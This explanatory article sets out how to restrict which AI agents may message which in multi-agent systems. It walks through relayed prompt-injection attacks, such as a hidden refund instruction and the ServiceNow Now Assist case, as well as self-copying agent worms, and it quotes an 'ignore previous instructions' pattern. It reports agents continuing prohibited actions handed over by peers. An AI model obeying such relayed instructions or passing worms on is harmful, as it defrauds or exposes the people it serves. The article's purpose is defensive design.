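# Restricting Which AI Agents May Talk to Which: Least-Privilege Communication in Multi-Agent Systems

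## What does it mean to restrict which agents may talk to which?

Least-privilege communication is a security rule for systems in which several AI agents work together. One agent may send messages to another only if someone has declared that channel beforehand, from a named sender to a named recipient. The software that carries the messages blocks all others. The rule applies a long-standing principle of computer security, least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the access its task needs. The principle usually governs access to files and tools, but here it governs which agents may send messages to which. Its use with AI agents is recent. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology noted in the Federal Register (2026) that some organizations had begun to build their agent systems on least privilege.

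### Agents and the messages between them

An agent here is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web search or an email client and exchanging messages. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarize what happened and save the summary. The agent works out that this request requires a search, some retrievals and a write to disk.

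A multi-agent system is several such agents working together. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one in commercial use, in which a lead agent splits a research question into parts, creates subagents that search in parallel, and combines their findings. The main benefit is added capacity, since each subagent has its own context window (the text a model can take into account at once).

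A company might answer customer email with six agents. Reader reads email from outside, Planner decides what each case needs and assigns the work, Records looks up customer data, Writer drafts replies, Mailer sends them, and Payments issues refunds. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, recommends a similar division. It advises separating agents by function, with strict boundaries on the handoffs between them, and suggests roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator".

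A conventional refund service accepts an order number and an amount through a fixed interface and returns an error for anything else. *InterSAGE* (2026) contrasts such services with agents, which reason over natural language and choose their tools as they go. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes code for a sample agent message, with fields for the sender, the receiver, the time, a type such as "request" or "inform", and natural-language content. A short function turns the message into part of the receiving agent's prompt, the text a model reads before it produces its next words. The sender's text is therefore in the same prompt as the receiver's own instructions, and the receiver may obey what the sender wrote.

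Attackers can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate can do this without access to the system. Security people call this version indirect prompt injection.

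The title makes a comparison with an older attack, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent that attack by passing the input as a parameter, which the database engine never interprets as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing inside it separates data from instructions. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix, and advises designers to concentrate on limiting what a model can do when it mistakes data for instructions.

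Christodorescu and colleagues note that agents are useful partly because they take up new instructions as they work. A tool's documentation, for example, changes an agent's behaviour, as it should. Even an agent that ignores every embedded command can go wrong, because any data it uses affects what it does next. Both points matter more when an agent reads another agent's messages than when it reads a web page, because acting on messages is often its whole job. Payments, for instance, exists to act on refund requests.

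*PCM* (2026) works through almost the same case, with one agent asking another to refund $120 on order 81. Common protocols for agents, such as Google's Agent2Agent and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, specify how a message is framed, addressed and transported, but leave the recipient to judge whether the message is true. If the recipient accepts a false claim, every agent further along builds on it. Restricting channels limits which agents can send the recipient claims, but doesn't make the recipient any better at judging them.

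### Channels and the shapes they form

Researchers usually describe the permitted conversations as a directed graph, G = (V, E), where V is the set of agents and E is a set of ordered pairs of agents. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) defines a channel as an edge (u, v) through which agent u sends messages to agent v. The edge (Reader, Planner) lets Reader write to Planner but does not let Planner reply, so a two-way conversation needs two channels. A team of n agents has n(n − 1) possible channels, because each agent can write to at most n − 1 others. The six-agent customer-service team has 6 × 5 = 30.

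The topology is the pattern the channels form. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), a study of how private data leaks inside agent teams, compares a star, a tree and a mesh of seven agents each. The table adds a seven-agent chain, in which messages run in one direction, and counts all other links as two-way.

| Topology | Who may write to whom | With seven agents | Channels |
|---|---|---|---|
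| Chain | Each agent writes to the next | One line of seven | 6 |
| Star | A coordinator exchanges messages with every worker; workers cannot write to one another | One coordinator, six workers | 12 |
| Tree | Each agent exchanges messages with the agent above it and any below it | One root, two sub-coordinators, four workers | 12 |
| Mesh | Every agent writes to every other | Seven peers | 42 |

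The coordinator is the agent at the centre of a star or the top of a tree, and it hands out tasks and relays results. The star and the tree each have twelve channels, but a message between two workers takes two steps in the star and four in the tree if the workers are under different sub-coordinators. The number of channels is therefore a crude guide to how far one agent's influence can spread (its reach).

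Real systems often take these shapes for reasons other than security. The research system that Anthropic built in 2025 is close to a star. Its subagents report to the lead agent and cannot coordinate with one another, a limit that Anthropic lists among the system's bottlenecks. Other systems have much more communication between agents. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) divides multi-agent systems into peer-to-peer designs, where one agent addresses another, and broadcast designs. A message broadcast to the whole team uses all of the sender's possible outgoing channels at once.

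The graph records which communications are permitted, not which ones occur. Li and colleagues point out that a topology specifies only which communications are possible, while the task and run-time routing determine which messages matter to the result. A team wired as a mesh might work as a chain for months. Its unused channels still deserve attention because an agent under an attacker's influence can start using them.

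### Refusing by default

With open communication, any agent may message any other unless someone has forbidden it. A channel list instead declares every permitted channel, and the software blocks all other messages.

If a team never changes, the two approaches can have the same effect. In the customer-service team, forbidding 23 of the 30 channels is the same as allowing only the other seven. The approaches differ when the company adds an agent. A seventh agent to translate foreign email would raise the number of possible channels from 30 to 42. All twelve new channels would work immediately under open communication, but under a channel list each would stay blocked until someone added it.

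The case for a list of permitted channels goes back to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for shared computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their principle of fail-safe defaults is to base access on permission rather than exclusion. Designers of any large system will overlook something. If they forget to permit a channel the team needs, a message fails and somebody notices, but if they forget to forbid a dangerous one, the team keeps working normally and the mistake can remain until an attacker finds it.

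Under least privilege, another of the eight principles, every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse. Each entry in a channel list should therefore correspond to some piece of work, and any entry that nobody can justify should be removed.

It is hard to know what an agent's job requires. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with phone apps. An app has a settled purpose, so its developer can state the necessary permissions in advance and a reviewer can check them against the code. An agent gets its task from an instruction, and the next instruction may change it. In their example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on an issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and then asks for a summary of the same issue.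 The two tasks need different permissions. A customer-service team with settled duties is more like the app, so a fixed channel list is more plausible there than for a general-purpose assistant.

Complete mediation, also from the 1975 paper, requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance, and a foolproof way to identify who is making the request. On a channel between agents, the system must therefore check every message, not only the first in a conversation. It must also establish who really sent each message, without relying on a "sender" line that the agent writes itself.

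Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of storing the results of permission checks, because a system can keep using a stored result after the permission has ended. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, an agent that sorts customer-support tickets keeps relying on stored authorization decisions after an attacker has compromised a scheduling component connected to it. Because little separates the agents, the attacker moves on to the ones that handle billing and refunds.

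*AgentKernel* (2026) counts other agents among an agent's untrusted sources of input, and finds that most frameworks leave the boundaries with such sources unguarded. One difficulty is deciding where to enforce the rules. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, agents lack the clean layers at which an operating system enforces its rules, and it makes no sense to write a browser agent's policy in terms of clicks and keystrokes. Message delivery seems a more promising place. Each delivery has a sender and a recipient, and a simple program can check that pair against a list without interpreting the message. Because it doesn't interpret the message, however, the program cannot distinguish good messages from bad ones.

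The fourth relevant principle is least common mechanism, which means sharing as little machinery as possible between users. Any shared mechanism, especially a shared variable, may carry information from one user to another. If Reader and Payments can both open the same notes file, text can pass between them even though no channel joins them. Such a file is an undeclared path, a route for information between agents that is missing from the channel list.

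The star also conflicts somewhat with this principle, though it satisfies another. Sending everything through a coordinator cuts the number of channels, but it makes the coordinator a mechanism that every other agent depends on. Saltzer and Schroeder thought it harder to certify a mechanism to the satisfaction of all its users than of one or two. They wrote that their principles "serve best as warnings" and did not regard them as absolute rules.

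### Permission to send and permission to act

A channel from Planner to Payments lets Planner add text to Payments' prompt. It does not let Planner issue a refund, because only Payments has the refund tool. Sending messages and using tools are separate permissions that are easy to confuse when drawing a diagram of a team.

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses three structures to keep them apart. Its example is a claim for a $100 expense reimbursement that nobody has in fact approved.

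- The communication graph records which agents can deliver messages to which. An edge in it grants neither the authority to approve a payment nor access to the payment tool.
- The authorization structure records whose signatures are enough to approve the payment. Under a two-of-three policy, any two of three designated signers will do.
- The execution graph records which agents can request the payment, and whether the tool checks the signatures before it pays.

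An agent may hold one of these permissions without the others. For example, a relay can pass on a signed approval that it had no right to sign. This separation also gives a simple measure of how hard an approval is to fake, which Zhu and colleagues call the authority cut and define as the size of the smallest group of signers who can approve an action. It is one under a single-signer rule and two when any two of three signers can approve. If the signers hold separate credentials and the honest ones never sign a false claim, an attacker has to compromise at least that many signers to fake an approval, regardless of the number of channels.

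Their experiments show why the distinction matters. When the proof of approval was invalid, two of the models, Nemotron and Llama, still requested the protected action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials, respectively. The tool checked the proofs and carried out none of these requests. Because the researchers had built it to reject invalid proofs, the models' request rates are the more informative result. The tool can still accept a false claim if compromised signers properly sign it, because a valid signature does not make a claim true.

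A team therefore needs both a channel list and tool permissions, because each leaves a gap on its own. Tool permissions can stop Reader from issuing refunds itself, but if Reader can write to Payments, and Payments tends to do as it is asked, Reader has something close to a refund tool. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with few privileges gets a more privileged program to act for them. A channel list alone could keep Reader away from Payments but still leave Payments able to refund any sum to anyone.

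### A first list for the six-agent team

A designer who starts from the work of the customer-service team, and asks which messages it needs, might write down seven channels.

| From | To | What the channel is for |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Reader | Asking for the next email, or for a detail in one |
| Reader | Planner | Reporting what the customer wrote |
| Planner | Records | Asking for a customer's data |
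| Records | Planner | Returning that data |
| Planner | Writer | Ordering a reply and supplying the facts for it |
| Writer | Mailer | Handing over the finished draft |
| Planner | Payments | Requesting a refund |

This is the first list. The software refuses the other 23 of the 30 possible channels, including Reader→Payments and Records→Mailer. The allowed channels mostly form a star with Planner as the coordinator, plus a short chain from Writer to Mailer. Only Reader and Records can write back to Planner. Mailer and Payments cannot write to any agent.

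## How does an attack travel between agents, and what does closing a channel stop?

An attacker who wants money from the six-agent team has to reach Payments, but outsiders can write only to Reader, by sending an email. The attack therefore has to pass from Reader to Payments in messages between agents, and each message needs a channel. The security argument for a channel list starts from this separation between the agents that strangers can reach and the agents that can do damage.

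### From an exposed agent to a powerful one

Suppose a customer's email contains an ordinary complaint followed by an instruction to refund $900. Reader reports the email's contents to Planner. Reader may have obeyed the instruction, or it may have only summarized the email accurately, including the instruction as something the customer wrote. Either way, the attacker gains, because Planner now sees the instruction in another agent's report instead of a stranger's email. If Planner takes it for a decision already made, it asks Payments for the refund. Payments pays because the request comes from Planner, the agent that always sends its refund requests.

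No agent exceeded its permissions, so a check at the refund tool would find nothing wrong. This is the confused deputy problem. Payments, the deputy, uses its authority for the attacker because the request doesn't show where it began.

The attack fails if Reader leaves the sentence out, Planner ignores it, or Payments questions the request. Each of these depends on a language model's judgement, which a channel list doesn't rely on. If Reader has no direct or indirect route to Planner, the sentence never arrives, however persuasive it is.

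An attack can get stronger as it moves inward, even though each new agent is another chance for a refusal. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) built 20 scenarios in which an agent could take a prohibited action, in areas such as finance, cloud recovery and identity management. On ordinary tasks, four model setups took the prohibited action in 0 to 5% of runs. When the researchers gave them another model's half-finished unsafe work and told them only to continue, the rate rose to between 40 and 95%. This was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers asked directly for the same harmful action.

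The test was harsher than a message from a colleague would be, because the researchers put the unsafe work into the agent's own history as if it were the agent's previous steps. They also ran each scenario only once per condition. Even so, it seems that an agent may refuse a harmful request from a stranger but continue with it when it looks like work in progress, and a message relayed by a trusted teammate looks much like that.

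### The ServiceNow case

In November 2025 the security company AppOmni published a working attack of this kind against Now Assist, the AI agent feature of ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for help-desk work. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, used two agents that come with the product. One could read, summarize and categorize help-desk tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. Only an administrator could use either agent.

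Costello created a user with few rights, who could file tickets but not read other people's. This user filed a ticket with an instruction hidden in its description for any agent that might read it. When the administrator had the first agent work on the ticket, that agent could not carry out the whole instruction, so the record-management agent helped. The contents of a ticket the user had no right to read ended up in the user's own ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role, and sent the contents of records out by email.

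Nobody had connected the two agents on purpose. Three defaults did it:

- Both of the language models on offer supported "agent discovery", which lets agents find one another.
- Agents deployed to the same place, such as the standard chat assistant, joined the same team automatically, often without the customer noticing.
- Every agent became discoverable when someone published it.

A component called the Orchestrator then searched the team for the discoverable agent best suited to a task. This is open communication within a team, though no one chose it.

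By default, a Now Assist agent acting as a deputy has the privileges of the user who started the interaction, not those of the person who wrote the text it is reading. ServiceNow's access rules stopped the low-privileged user from opening the confidential ticket, but they let an agent working for an administrator open it because administrators are allowed to.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that these behaviours were intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risks. According to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*, the company did not plan to change the product. This position has some merit, since the feature is meant to let agents find each other and customers can change every setting involved. But a customer who doesn't know that the agents share a team has no reason to look for the setting that separates them.

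The Hacker News lists four recommended measures. Customers should run privileged agents in supervised mode, so that a person reviews each action first. They should also keep disabled a property that overrides supervision (it is off by default), divide agents into teams by duty, and monitor what the agents do. AppOmni sells a product for this monitoring. Supervision may matter most, since Costello writes that these attacks succeed only when tools can run without anyone's approval.

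Dividing agents into teams is the measure that restricts channels. It works as a coarse channel list that lets agents communicate only within their own team, so an agent that only reads tickets cannot call on one in another team that changes records. Costello says some risk remains because a misled agent can still use its own team's capabilities.

The ticket agent did not have to know that the record-management agent existed, because the Orchestrator could find it. If a designer had closed the direct channel between the two agents but left both connected to a coordinator that passes requests along, the attack would still have had a route.

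### Why the first list does not protect Payments

The first list for the six-agent team has this flaw. It cuts the channels from 30 to seven, a reduction of 77%, but agents can still influence teammates through others. The number of ordered pairs in which the first agent can reach the second, directly or indirectly, falls only from 30 to 16. Reader, Planner and Records can each reach all five teammates. Writer can reach only Mailer, and Mailer and Payments can reach nobody.

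The number of reachable pairs therefore falls by a little under half, but Reader, the agent that matters most, can still influence five agents, as it could before. This is because Reader can write to Planner, which is a coordinator. An agent that can write to a coordinator can reach every agent the coordinator can, provided it can get the coordinator to pass on what it sends.

Only one route now leads from Reader to Payments, and it consists of Reader→Planner and Planner→Payments. A designer who wants to separate the two agents must close one of these channels. Closing Planner→Payments would end refunds altogether. The second list therefore closes Reader→Planner and replaces it with Reader→Writer, leaving the other six channels alone:

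| From | To |
|---|---|
| Planner | Reader |
| Reader | Writer |
| Planner | Records |
| Records | Planner |
| Planner | Writer |
| Writer | Mailer |
| Planner | Payments |

This list also has seven channels, but Reader can now reach only Writer and Mailer. The number of reachable pairs drops to 13. An instruction in an email can no longer reach Payments through any sequence of permitted messages.

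Closing Reader→Planner removes considerable functionality. Planner can still instruct Reader to open a particular email, but it never receives the contents. It therefore cannot decide what a case needs or order a refund in response to a customer's email, so an employee or a web form would have to start refunds instead. This loss is hard to separate from the protection, because Planner cannot respond to an email whose contents cannot influence it. A designer might prefer to keep Reader→Planner but limit it to fixed-format messages, which restrict what Reader can send.

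The second list also leaves two dangers in place. Writer now receives the text of outside emails from Reader and customer data from Planner, so untrusted text and private data are combined in Writer instead of Planner. Writer's drafts go directly to Mailer, which sends them out. A hostile email could tell Writer to include another customer's details in the reply, if Writer has them.

The other danger is Records, which can still message every agent. Customers often write some of what a customer database holds, such as delivery notes or the text of old complaints. An attacker could bypass Reader by planting an instruction there and waiting for Records to return it to Planner, which can still message Payments. The hostile text in the ServiceNow attack was also in a stored record. Costello warns that an agent is particularly exposed when it reads fields filled in by someone other than the user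 who invoked it.

### Putting numbers on the routes

We can compare the lists with a simple probability model. In this model, Reader already carries the injected instruction, and each passage of the instruction along a channel is a hop. At each hop, the receiving agent has a 0.5 probability of accepting the instruction and either acting on it or passing it on, independently of every other hop. The 0.5 is arbitrary and only keeps the arithmetic easy.

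Under the first list, the instruction reaches Payments only if both hops succeed, which has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In the open team, it can go straight to Payments or through any one of the other four agents. The direct route fails with probability 0.5 and each two-hop route with probability 0.75, so all five fail with probability 0.5 × 0.75⁴, or about 0.16, and at least one succeeds with probability 0.84. Including longer routes would raise this to 0.92. Under the second list, no route exists and the probability is 0.

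| | Open team | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | 30 | 7 | 7 |
| Reachable ordered pairs | 30 | 16 | 13 |
| Agents within Reader's reach | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Chance that Reader's instruction steers Payments | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Chance that Reader's instruction steers Writer | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Chance that an instruction from Records steers Payments | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

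As the row for Writer shows, the second list doubles the chance that a hostile email steers the replies, because it gives Reader a direct channel to Writer. Whether the swap is worthwhile depends on whether the company is more worried about false refunds than leaked data.

Making the route longer, as the first list does, helps much more when agents are already hard to fool. If the chance per hop is 0.1, the first list cuts the risk to Payments from about 0.14 to 0.01. If it is 0.9, the risk falls only from nearly 1 to 0.81. Removing the route altogether works equally well in both cases.

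### What the independence assumption hides

Agents in one team often run on the same model, in which case a message that fools one of them will probably fool the next. In the extreme case, a given text either works on every agent or works on none, with equal chances. It then reaches Payments with probability 0.5 both in the open team and under the first list, so the extra hop and the 23 missing channels don't lower this probability. Under the second list, it is still 0. Real teams will fall somewhere between this case and full independence, so the 0.25 in the table is probably too optimistic.

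Attackers can also try more than once. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that spreads itself between AI assistants on OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent platform. Allowing up to three attempts on each target raised the success rate by 8 to 24 percentage points, depending on the AI model. In the simple model, three independent attempts at each hop would raise the chance of getting through one hop from 0.5 to 0.875, and through two hops from 0.25 to 0.77.

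Copying errors can also weaken an attack. When the *AgentWorm* attack relied on the assistants to write out the hostile text themselves, the instructions became vaguer as they spread, and a coordinator's directive turned into a peer's suggestion. Text copied this way had a 0.74 chance of surviving each further hop, compared with 0.86 when the assistants passed on a link to a web page and 0.96 when they recommended a software package containing the attack. At those rates, the chances of crossing two hops would be 0.55, 0.74 and 0.92 respectively. For a channel list, this means that a message carrying a link may be more dangerous after several hops than one carrying only text.

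The model also assumes that every agent is equally likely to refuse, although their jobs differ. Planner, which weighs reports and decides what to do, might be more likely than Payments to notice something odd. Averaging the two doesn't show which hop the defence depends on.

### Messages that copy themselves

The injected refund request had one destination, but a self-copying message also tells each recipient to pass the whole message on, so every agent that obeys becomes a new source. An early example was Morris II, a self-replicating prompt that spread between email assistants. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits it with showing that such attacks were feasible.

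In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested a self-copying instruction on teams of agents running on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. They arranged the agents in a line and planted the instruction in a document that the first agent read. In one version, every agent saw the whole message history. In the other, each saw only part of the history from the agents before it. The attack succeeded about 20% less often with partial histories, because a single agent that failed to pass the instruction on stopped it from spreading. An instruction that did not copy itself rarely got past the second agent with partial histories, but the self-copying one still often got through.

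They also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents who talked in random pairs. The infection took over all ten agents in the smallest town in about five turns, and a town of 20 in about six. It spread by getting the agents' memory systems to rate it as highly important. Without that high rating, the agents stopped recalling it and it died out after three turns.

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made the same point on a much larger scale in *Agent Smith*. They simulated up to one million agents chatting in random pairs and put a specially altered image into one agent's memory. After 27 to 31 rounds, nearly all the agents carried the image and behaved harmfully. The infection spreads exponentially until most agents carry it, so a system's size offers little protection. By their formula, if every exposure infects and no agent recovers, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than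 infecting a million.

They also calculated that the infection dies out in the long run if β ≤ 2γ, where β is the chance that an infected agent infects the partner it questions and γ is the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. The factor of two arises because only half the agents ask questions in any round and only the askers can infect. Any agent could meet any other in this simulation, so the infection could die out only through recovery. A channel list instead restricts which agents can meet.

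Those models are long out of date, but the attacks still work on newer ones. Zhang and colleagues tested their attack on unmodified OpenClaw software in an isolated network. In 63% of 2,250 trials across five models, the attack installed itself, ran and passed itself on. The rate ranged from 40% to 84% depending on the model. In September 2026, *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested more recent models in simulated offices of 30 assistants. The attack reached 60 to 80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and 90 to 100% of those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The paper also relays a report from OpenAI that self-copying injections emerged during adversarial training of its models. The injections copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages, though OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools.

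The assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* had no channels between them. The attack travelled in the documents their users exchanged, and a channel list has no effect on that undeclared path. The spread was uneven. In the large offices, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, and the most prolific fifth caused 69% of the transmissions. The three biggest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run. If the same holds for messages, a designer with limited time should look first at the agents with the most recipients.

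### When does an infection die out?

Epidemiologists have a general rule for this. Let β be the chance that an infected agent infects a given neighbour in one round, and δ the chance that an infected agent recovers. Write the channels as a table of ones and zeros, the adjacency matrix, with a one wherever a channel exists, and call its largest eigenvalue λ. Roughly speaking, λ is the factor by which the number of possible routes grows with each extra hop. The infection dies out if

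β/δ < 1/λ.

Above that value, it can persist. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) states the rule formally, and *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) traces it to a 2003 paper by Wang, Chakrabarti, Wang and Faloutsos.

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same condition for teams of agents. While only a few agents carry a false claim, each round multiplies their number by about (1 − δ) + βλ, where 1 − δ is the share of carriers that have not recovered and βλ is the number of new infections per carrier. The number of carriers shrinks if this sum is below 1, which means βλ < δ.

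In a mesh of 50 agents, every agent has 49 neighbours, so λ is 49. In a star of the same size, an infected coordinator can infect 49 workers in one round, and each of them can infect the coordinator in the next. The potential growth is 49-fold over two rounds, or √49 = 7-fold per round, so λ is 7. The thresholds are 1/49 (about 0.02) for the mesh and 1/7 (about 0.14) for the star. If one infected agent in ten recovers each round, the infection dies out in the mesh only when β is below 0.002, and in the star only when β is below 0.014. Replacing the mesh with the star cuts the number of channels by 96%, from 2,450 to 98, and makes the team seven times more tolerant of infection, which is a real gain but much smaller than the channel count suggests.

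The recovery rate may also be too low to help. When Xie and colleagues fitted their model to false claims spreading among real agents, they got a recovery rate between 0 and 0.025 per round. The chance of passing the claim along a channel was 0.37 in a mesh, 0.67 in a star and 0.92 in a chain. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that once their attack had written itself into an assistant's configuration file, it was still there after five restarts in all 90 trials.

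With numbers like these, removing channels cannot bring a team below the threshold as long as the remaining channels contain a loop, meaning a route by which a message can return to the agent that sent it. Any set of channels with a loop has a λ of at least 1, so the team is above the threshold whenever β is larger than δ. For the six-agent team, λ is 5 with open communication, 1.41 under the first list and 1 under the second, where Planner and Records still write to each other. Faster recovery alone might not be enough either. In a 50-agent star with β at 0.37, the infection could keep growing even if the operator reset every infected agent after each round, because λ is 7 and 0.37 × 7 is about 2.6.

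The threshold concerns whether an infection can sustain itself, not whether it can reach a particular agent, so it is easy to misread for a small team. A one-way chain has no loops, so its λ is 0 and no infection can circulate in it, but an instruction can still travel from one end to the other and cause damage there. The threshold also does not depend on where the infection starts, though Xie and colleagues found that a false claim planted at the hub of a star infected every agent, while one planted at a worker infected only 10 to 16%.

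The mathematical support for the rule also varies. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) extends it to a wide range of diseases, but assumes that every link runs both ways. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* shows that a star-shaped network has no sharp threshold if recovered members can never catch the infection again. On a platform with thousands of assistants, λ is a useful warning about how connected the population has become, but a designer with six agents and one-way channels learns more from listing which ones can reach Payments.

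### Which attacks does a channel list narrow?

Injecting instructions is only one way to abuse messages between agents. OWASP (2025), a foundation best known for its lists of common software security flaws, published a list of the ten most critical risks for AI agents on December 9, 2025. The seventh, ASI07, is insecure inter-agent communication, which OWASP illustrates with forged messages that misdirected whole clusters of agents. SecureFlag's *Insecure Inter-Agent Communication Vulnerability in LLM* explains that without authentication and protection against tampering, attackers can intercept, forge, alter, replay or block messages.

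The usual remedies for ASI07 are encryption, proof of the sender's identity, and signatures that reveal any change to a message. These protect the messages on a channel, whereas a channel list determines whether the channel exists. In the refund attack, Planner sent the request to Payments and nobody altered it on the way, so a signature check would have passed.

As summarized in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, ASI01, agent goal hijack, covers malicious content that changes what an agent is trying to do, so relayed injection fits better there. Recruiting stronger agents fits better under ASI03, identity and privilege abuse, which covers agents that misuse inherited access. Flooding, which means sending so many messages that agents cannot do their work, has no entry of its own but comes closest to ASI08, cascading failures, when the overload spreads. Wu and colleagues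 mention an attack called CORBA, in which harmless-looking instructions set agents exchanging pointless messages until collaboration stops. A team without loops in its channels could not keep such an exchange going.

| Attack | Closest OWASP entry | Does a channel list narrow it? | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relayed injection: hostile text passes from agent to agent | ASI01 | Yes, if it removes every route to the target | Permitted channels still carry hostile text |
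| Recruiting a stronger agent | ASI03 | Yes, if the weaker agent cannot reach the stronger one even through a coordinator | Misuse of the agents still within reach |
| Eavesdropping on messages | ASI07 | Partly, because fewer agents receive each message | Interception on the network, which calls for encryption |
| Impersonating another agent | ASI07 | Only if the software verifies who sent each message | A forged message from a permitted sender |
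| Flooding agents with messages | ASI08, if the overload spreads | Partly, because fewer agents can write to each recipient | A permitted sender can still send too much, which calls for rate limits |

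## How are permitted channels written down in agent software?

A channel list takes effect once a developer enters it as settings in the software that runs the team. Usually that software is a framework, a library or product with ready-made parts for building agents. Few frameworks support a list like the second one, which allows seven one-way channels and blocks everything else. Some settings that look like such a list control something else.

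### What is allowed when nobody sets anything

Most frameworks allow open communication by default. Microsoft's AutoGen can run a team as a group chat in which agents take turns, and one setting determines which agent may speak after which. According to Microsoft, the default is "None", which lets any agent speak after any other. AG2, which continues AutoGen's original code, has the same default. In Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), agents form a tree, and by default an agent can transfer the conversation to its parent or any sibling, according to *Delegation & Transfer Control Reference*, a third-party guide.

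OpenClaw's defaults are just as open. Under those listed in its *Configuration* as of September 2026, every agent can message every other agent and read its past conversations. This may be a recent change, since *Agent-to-Agent Communications*, one user's July 2026 account of a working setup, described a narrower default under which an agent could see only its own session and the ones it had started. Operators who relied on that default without writing it into their configuration may find their agents connected after an update.

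An operator can use an allow list to limit which OpenClaw agents can reach each other, but the software treats an empty list as no list. Deleting an agent also removes its name from the list. If that was the only name left, every remaining agent can reach every other again, which is the opposite of the fail-safe default Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. A list containing only blank entries, however, denies everything. Starting a helper agent is a separate permission with a much stricter default, which lets an agent start helpers only under its own identity.

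Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has two main ways to divide work. Subagents report to the conversation that started them, while members of an agent team message each other directly, according to Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel*. Teams are off by default. Once a user turns them on, any teammate can message any other by name, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*. Any subagent that Claude names then also starts as a teammate, and Claude may name one without being asked. A group of agents that can all message each other can therefore form without anyone requesting it, much as ServiceNow's defaults put agents on the same team.

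In Agency Swarm, an open-source framework, developers list which agents may start an exchange with which others, and any exchange not on the list is blocked.

### Direction and replies

In Agency Swarm, the pair `[ceo, dev]` lets the CEO agent initiate communication with the Developer agent. The Developer needs a separate pair to initiate communication with the CEO. AutoGen's setting is also directional. Google's ADK reference lists one switch for transfers to the parent and another for transfers to siblings. ADK has no switch for transfers to children, so a parent can always hand over to them, as the third-party guide *Transfer Control* explains.

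OpenClaw's allow list names agents instead of pairs of agents. A message goes through if both the sender and the recipient are on the list, so any listed agent can message any other. Every agent in the customer-service team uses at least one channel in the second list, so all six must be on OpenClaw's list, which then permits all 30 channels.

*Agent-to-Agent Communications* describes one user's workaround for this limit. Only the main agent has the tools for listing sessions and reading transcripts. The other agents can still send messages, and their workspace files list the recipients they should use. Withholding the tools is a real restriction, but the recipient lists are only instructions, which an agent under an attacker's influence may ignore.

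Replies cause more trouble than the direction of a channel does. In Agency Swarm, an answer returns to the agent that asked, without the developer having to declare a second pair. A Claude Code subagent likewise returns its result to its caller. In OpenClaw's *Session Tools*, a sender can wait for the answer, after which the two agents may alternate messages for up to five turns. This is convenient and usually what the developer wants, but the answer enters the asker's prompt as text, like any other message.

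Allowing replies without separate permission defeats the purpose of the second list, which was to close Reader→Planner, because the list keeps Planner→Reader. If Reader can automatically answer Planner's question, the hostile email is back in Planner's prompt, one step from Payments. With replies counted, the seven channels become twelve, and every agent can reach every other.

Removing the Planner→Reader channel would not be enough, because Writer also reads what Reader sends, and Writer's answers return to Planner too. The developer would have to replace both agents' answers with a fixed acknowledgement such as "received". Agency Swarm seems to allow this, since its *Advanced Communication Flows* lets developers substitute their own code for the code that carries messages.

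### What happens to a forbidden message

Claude Code refuses unpermitted channels more explicitly than the other frameworks here. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a coordinator's definition can include `Agent(worker, researcher)`, which lets it start only those two types of subagent. An attempt to start another type fails, and only the permitted types appear in the coordinator's prompt.

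The restriction has gaps that a developer could easily miss:

- It applies only to an agent that runs the main conversation. Inside a subagent's own definition, Claude Code ignores the names in the parentheses, and by default subagents can start further subagents up to three layers down.
- Claude Code ignores a settings field that it doesn't recognize, without reporting an error. A developer who misspells the field for forbidden tools has forbidden nothing.
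- A developer can withhold the message-sending tool from an ordinary subagent, though only for all recipients at once. Teammates that run inside the lead's own process keep the tool even if their definition forbids it.

Agent teams have no list of permitted channels. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews each message between agents and can block it before delivery. Its decision is based on the message's content and may differ the next time.

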